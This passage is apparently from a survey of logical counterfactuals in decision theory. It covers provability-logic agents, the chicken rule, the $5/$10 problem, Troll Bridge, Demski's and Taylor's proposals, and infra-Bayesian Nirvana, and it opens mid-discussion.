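One commenter recognized the same backward step but still considered proof length the best candidate. An agent seems to need some reasoning from an action back to the mathematical facts behind it to work out what related programs do. Like an agent that only replaces its own program, an agent that never reasons backward misses the predictor's translation of that program.

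*Counterfactual Induction* builds proof length into a variant of the logical inductor, partly because traders can cheaply distort ordinary conditional probabilities when the condition is very unlikely. The resulting values aren't probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events happens, and every statement that it is among a given one, two or three of them has a value of about 1/2. The four statements that each rule out one event then have a total value of about 2, but their probabilities must add up to 3. A market that used these values as probabilities would lose money. The author had not managed to show that all the requirements on these values can hold together.

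Proof length therefore gives the $10 bill a value even when the agent is certain it won't take the bill, but that value can be wrong. Work on the logical side continues with Więckowski (2025). *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* develops rules for reasoning from counterfactual assumptions in which proofs, rather than possible worlds, determine what a counterfactual means. The rules cover counterfactual reasoning in general and don't address agents that know their own programs.

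### Agents defined in provability logic

Another approach keeps the material implication but arranges the agent's search so that it never acts on a spurious one. Provability logic, which studies the statement "PA proves P" apart from the rest of arithmetic, lets us calculate what such an agent does, one level at a time. At level 0, PA is treated as proving everything. At each higher level, it is treated as proving a sentence if that sentence is true at all lower levels. If the agent's program depends on its own output only through what PA proves, the calculated choice eventually stops changing from level to level, and that stable choice is the one the agent actually makes.

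Suppose the agent has no chicken rule and looks for proofs about the highest payoff first. It starts with "if A() = 5, then U() = 10", then tries "if A() = 10, then U() = 10", and then moves on to lower payoffs. As soon as it finds that PA proves a sentence, it takes the bill named in that sentence.

| Level | Is "if $5, then 10" provable? | Is "if $10, then 10" provable? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
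| 0 | yes | yes | takes the $5, receives $5 |
| 1 | no | yes | takes the $10, receives $10 |
| 2 and above | no | yes | takes the $10, receives $10 |

At level 0, the agent stops at its first sentence, takes the $5 and receives only $5. This makes the first sentence false at level 0, so PA doesn't prove it at any higher level. The second sentence is true at level 0 because the agent doesn't take the $10 there, and it stays true at every higher level.

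The agent's program has no clause that checks whether PA has disproved an action, but level 0 supplies the implicit exploration step that *Musings on Exploration* describes. Level 0 represents the nonstandard models in which PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the $5 in those models, so PA can't rule out either bill, and the agent stays uncertain of its own choice.

Changing the order of the first two sentences removes even this uncertainty. The agent then takes the $10 at every level, so PA proves A() = 10. PA also proves the spurious sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 10", but the agent stops at the correct sentence before reaching this one, so it chooses well despite knowing what it will do.

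The search works in either order for the same reason. If PA is sound, the sentence the agent acts on is true, so the agent receives the payoff it expects. If another bill paid more, the agent would already have found the correct sentence about that bill and acted on it. Searching from the highest payoff down therefore excludes the spurious statements the agent would act on, but may not exclude others. This assumes that PA can prove what each bill pays.

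PA can't do this for the $10 bill in Eisenstat's problem. But if the agent adds "PA is consistent" to its axioms, it can derive the $10 payoff from the program and takes the bill. More generally, if provability logic can express the problem and the payoff depends only on the action, enough axioms of this type let the agent find the best action. No fixed set of axioms is enough for every problem, since someone can always design a bill that pays only if the agent's stronger system is consistent.

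These agents need an oracle to determine that a proof doesn't exist. *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* describes an ordinary program that searches proofs in order of length and follows the chicken rule if it finds a disproof of an action before a payoff. (The author first presented this as new, then added that Nesov had identified it as the chicken rule.) As with Nesov's time-limited rule, the search has to run long enough, because if it stops at the first payoff, it may miss the disproof that would expose a short spurious proof.

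### Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests that there may be no correct procedure for evaluating counterfactuals. Demski, who credits Eisenstat with this view, proposes treating them the way probability theory treats beliefs about the weather. Probability theory requires the probabilities of rain and no rain tomorrow to add up to 1, but it doesn't determine how likely rain is. Similarly, an agent may start with almost any beliefs about what its actions would bring, and a theory of counterfactuals should only rule out irrational combinations.

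In the most permissive version, the main rule is that if the agent believes an action would have some result, and it takes the action, the result must follow. The agent has no chicken rule or forced exploration, and takes whichever action looks best. Its value for the $10 bill is a separate belief, not a ratio of probabilities, so the value exists even if the agent is certain it will take the $5. But the value can be wrong, because an agent that thinks the $10 bill is worthless and never takes it doesn't break the rule.

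This freedom is enough to pass Troll Bridge. The argument against crossing depends on the claim that if PA proves that crossing brings −10, the agent won't cross for the expected payoff. Under Demski's proposal, the agent could have such a proof and still expect +10 from crossing. It would then cross for a good reason, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. A proof that crossing brings −10 would no longer make that true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

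Demski nevertheless rejects the permissive version. He claims that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, he can construct a Dutch book against it, a set of bets that the agent accepts and is sure to lose on. He therefore wants the two to agree in every real situation but not by definition. Suppose an agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing are both +10. If PA proved that crossing brings −10, the conditional expectation would fall, but the counterfactual one could stay at +10, and the agent would cross safely. So PA has no such proof, the conditional expectation doesn't fall, and the two never actually differ.

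It is hard to say what would make them agree. Demski considers a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the big one. Let p be the probability that the agent takes only the big box. On the physical hypothesis, taking only the big box is worth 10p dollars and taking both is worth 10p + 1 dollars. On the logical hypothesis, taking only the big box is worth $10 and taking both is worth $1. If p is 0.5, the physical hypothesis predicts $5 for taking only the big box and $6 for taking both.

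Now suppose the agent takes one box and receives $10, as the logical hypothesis predicted. The physical hypothesis survives because, with p now known to be 1, it implies that both boxes would have paid $11, which nobody can check. A trader who bet that both boxes would have paid $1 probably loses the money for good, even though the bet was right. According to Demski, the agent may go on believing the physical hypothesis forever.

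Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* proposes a learning scheme with a similar weakness. Traders receive a possible action as input and predict what would follow, but the scheme scores them only on the action the agent takes. A trader can therefore predict that the $10 bill is worthless and lose nothing as long as the agent takes the $5. Benson-Tilsen thought the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals.

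Demski's preferred fix is a contract that refunds the bet if the agent doesn't take the action. The trader with the logical hypothesis would then get back the money it bet on taking both boxes and profit from its correct prediction about one box. Ordinary conditional bets already give this refund, but their prices follow proofs, so they fail at the bridge. Demski wants bets whose prices don't have to follow proofs, but as of 2021 he had not yet constructed them.

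He also thinks that an agent using these bets would most likely still need the chicken rule, because a bet on an action that never happens is always refunded. The version that learns better would then again force the agent to stay uncertain of its own choice. This may not rule out crossing the bridge for a good reason, since the agent could cross because crossing looked valuable as well as because of the chicken rule.

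### Treating the program as part of the choice

Taylor questions whether anyone needs logical counterfactuals. In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, she imagines a robot that reads its source code, called "A", and then takes action X. It later simulates A and finds that A outputs X. The robot still feels that it could have taken action Y. But with its program held fixed, taking Y would require a world in which A outputs Y, which is a contradiction.

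One of Taylor's alternatives is that there is no fact about what the robot would have done. Before it chooses, the robot is uncertain and can use material implications to compare its options. Taylor once held this view but came to think it makes judgments depend too much on the judge, since someone who already knows what A outputs would assess the same choice differently. She also says the view probably needs the chicken rule.

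Her other alternative lets the program vary with the choice. If the robot had taken Y, its policy and therefore its program would have been different, say "B", and it would have read B when it looked at its code. An agent that reasons this way can prove that program A takes the $5 and still value the $10 bill, because an agent that takes the $10 isn't running A. Taylor concludes that the chicken rule is unnecessary.

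The value is correct only if the agent imagines the correct world for program B. The programmers must have written B for some reason, so imagining B changes the past as well as the action. Demski objects that this could make the imagined world very different from the real one. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between going left for $10 and going right for $5. To explain a program that goes right despite this experience, the agent might have to imagine a world where going right usually pays $100.

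Demski adds a series of exceptional programs to the example. Once N rounds have passed, the Nth program goes right whenever it has done so in no more than 1/N of the rounds so far. If a tenth of the worlds that produce such programs are unusually rich, the agent should find a tempting one by about N = 10. Whenever the agent has gone right on less than 10% of rounds, it imitates that program and goes right again, so it gives up about 50 cents a round forever, as if it were exploring at a rate of 10%. Demski admits that this outcome is far from certain.

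Taylor replies that the usual kind of logical counterfactual is even stranger, because it requires a program that always picks the best option to pick the worse one. She finds it more natural to conclude, if the agent goes right, that its program isn't a perfect optimizer. She concedes that her theory isn't worked out, but argues that it is more promising because no contradiction rules it out. Troll Bridge may still be a problem, because if the agent imagines B as a copy of A with a special exception for crossing, the troll may count the exception as a bad reason to cross.

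Her agent also has to evaluate policies as if it hadn't yet read its own code and didn't know which program it was, even if it has since found out. This is still uncertainty about itself, though it requires no randomness.

### Worst cases and impossible predictions

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses don't describe the world completely. An ordinary Bayesian gives each possibility a probability, but an infra-Bayesian agent may have a set of possibilities without probabilities. It chooses the policy with the best worst case.

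For a problem with a predictor, the set contains one possibility for each policy the predictor might have expected. If the agent acts against the prediction in one of them, that possibility can't be the real one, so the theory gives it the highest possible reward, which its developers call Nirvana. Since the agent looks only at the worst case, an impossible combination can't lower a policy's value. In Newcomb's problem, this gives the following results.

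| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| **Takes both** | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. If it used the usual payoffs for the impossible combinations, the worst case would be $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so it would take both.

In effect, the device discards the possibilities that conflict with an action and judges the action by the worst of the rest. If nothing is left, the action gets the highest reward, whereas ordinary conditioning would give 0/0. Suppose the agent's only possibility is that it takes the $5 and receives $5. Taking the $10 then leads to Nirvana, so the agent takes the $10.

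Benson-Tilsen's safe search order, which tests the highest payoff first, also makes an action more attractive if the agent's beliefs rule that action out. That case never arises in a sound system, but an infra-Bayesian agent can start with a false prediction of its own behavior, act against it and so learn that it was false.

An infra-Bayesian agent would act against a correct prediction too. If the only possibility it considers is that it takes the $10 and receives $10, taking the $5 leads to Nirvana, so it takes the $5. To choose well, it needs at least one possibility for each bill in which it takes that bill. This is also self-uncertainty, represented by a set of possibilities instead of a probability for each action.

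Nirvana doesn't correct a false belief about what a bill pays. If the agent's possibilities are that it takes the $5 and receives $5, or takes the $10 and receives nothing, it takes the $5 and never learns that it was wrong. In the discussion of Demski's post, one of the theory's developers says that an agent can learn if its environment has no traps. The developer's example uses a finite set of hypotheses about separate episodes and Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm. Exp3 chooses at random and keeps trying every option, so the agent still learns by exploring.

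For the device to work, the contradiction must also have some chance of occurring. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent that would take one box after seeing the million must still consider the possibility that the predictor expected it to take both. Then the million is missing, so the agent never gets to show that the prediction was wrong. Its worst case is $1,000, the same as for an agent that would take both. But if the predictor provides the million by mistake 1% of the time, the mistake acts like a tremble and gives an agent that takes one box a 1% chance of contradicting the false prediction. If the reward for doing so is large enough, being expected to take both is no longer the worst case, and the agent prefers to take one box.

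It is unclear how the theory would deal with Troll Bridge. Demski points out that the troll's argument works against agents that give probability 1 to whatever they can prove, and that infra-Bayesian agents don't have to do this. The developer suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but didn't know what the result would be.
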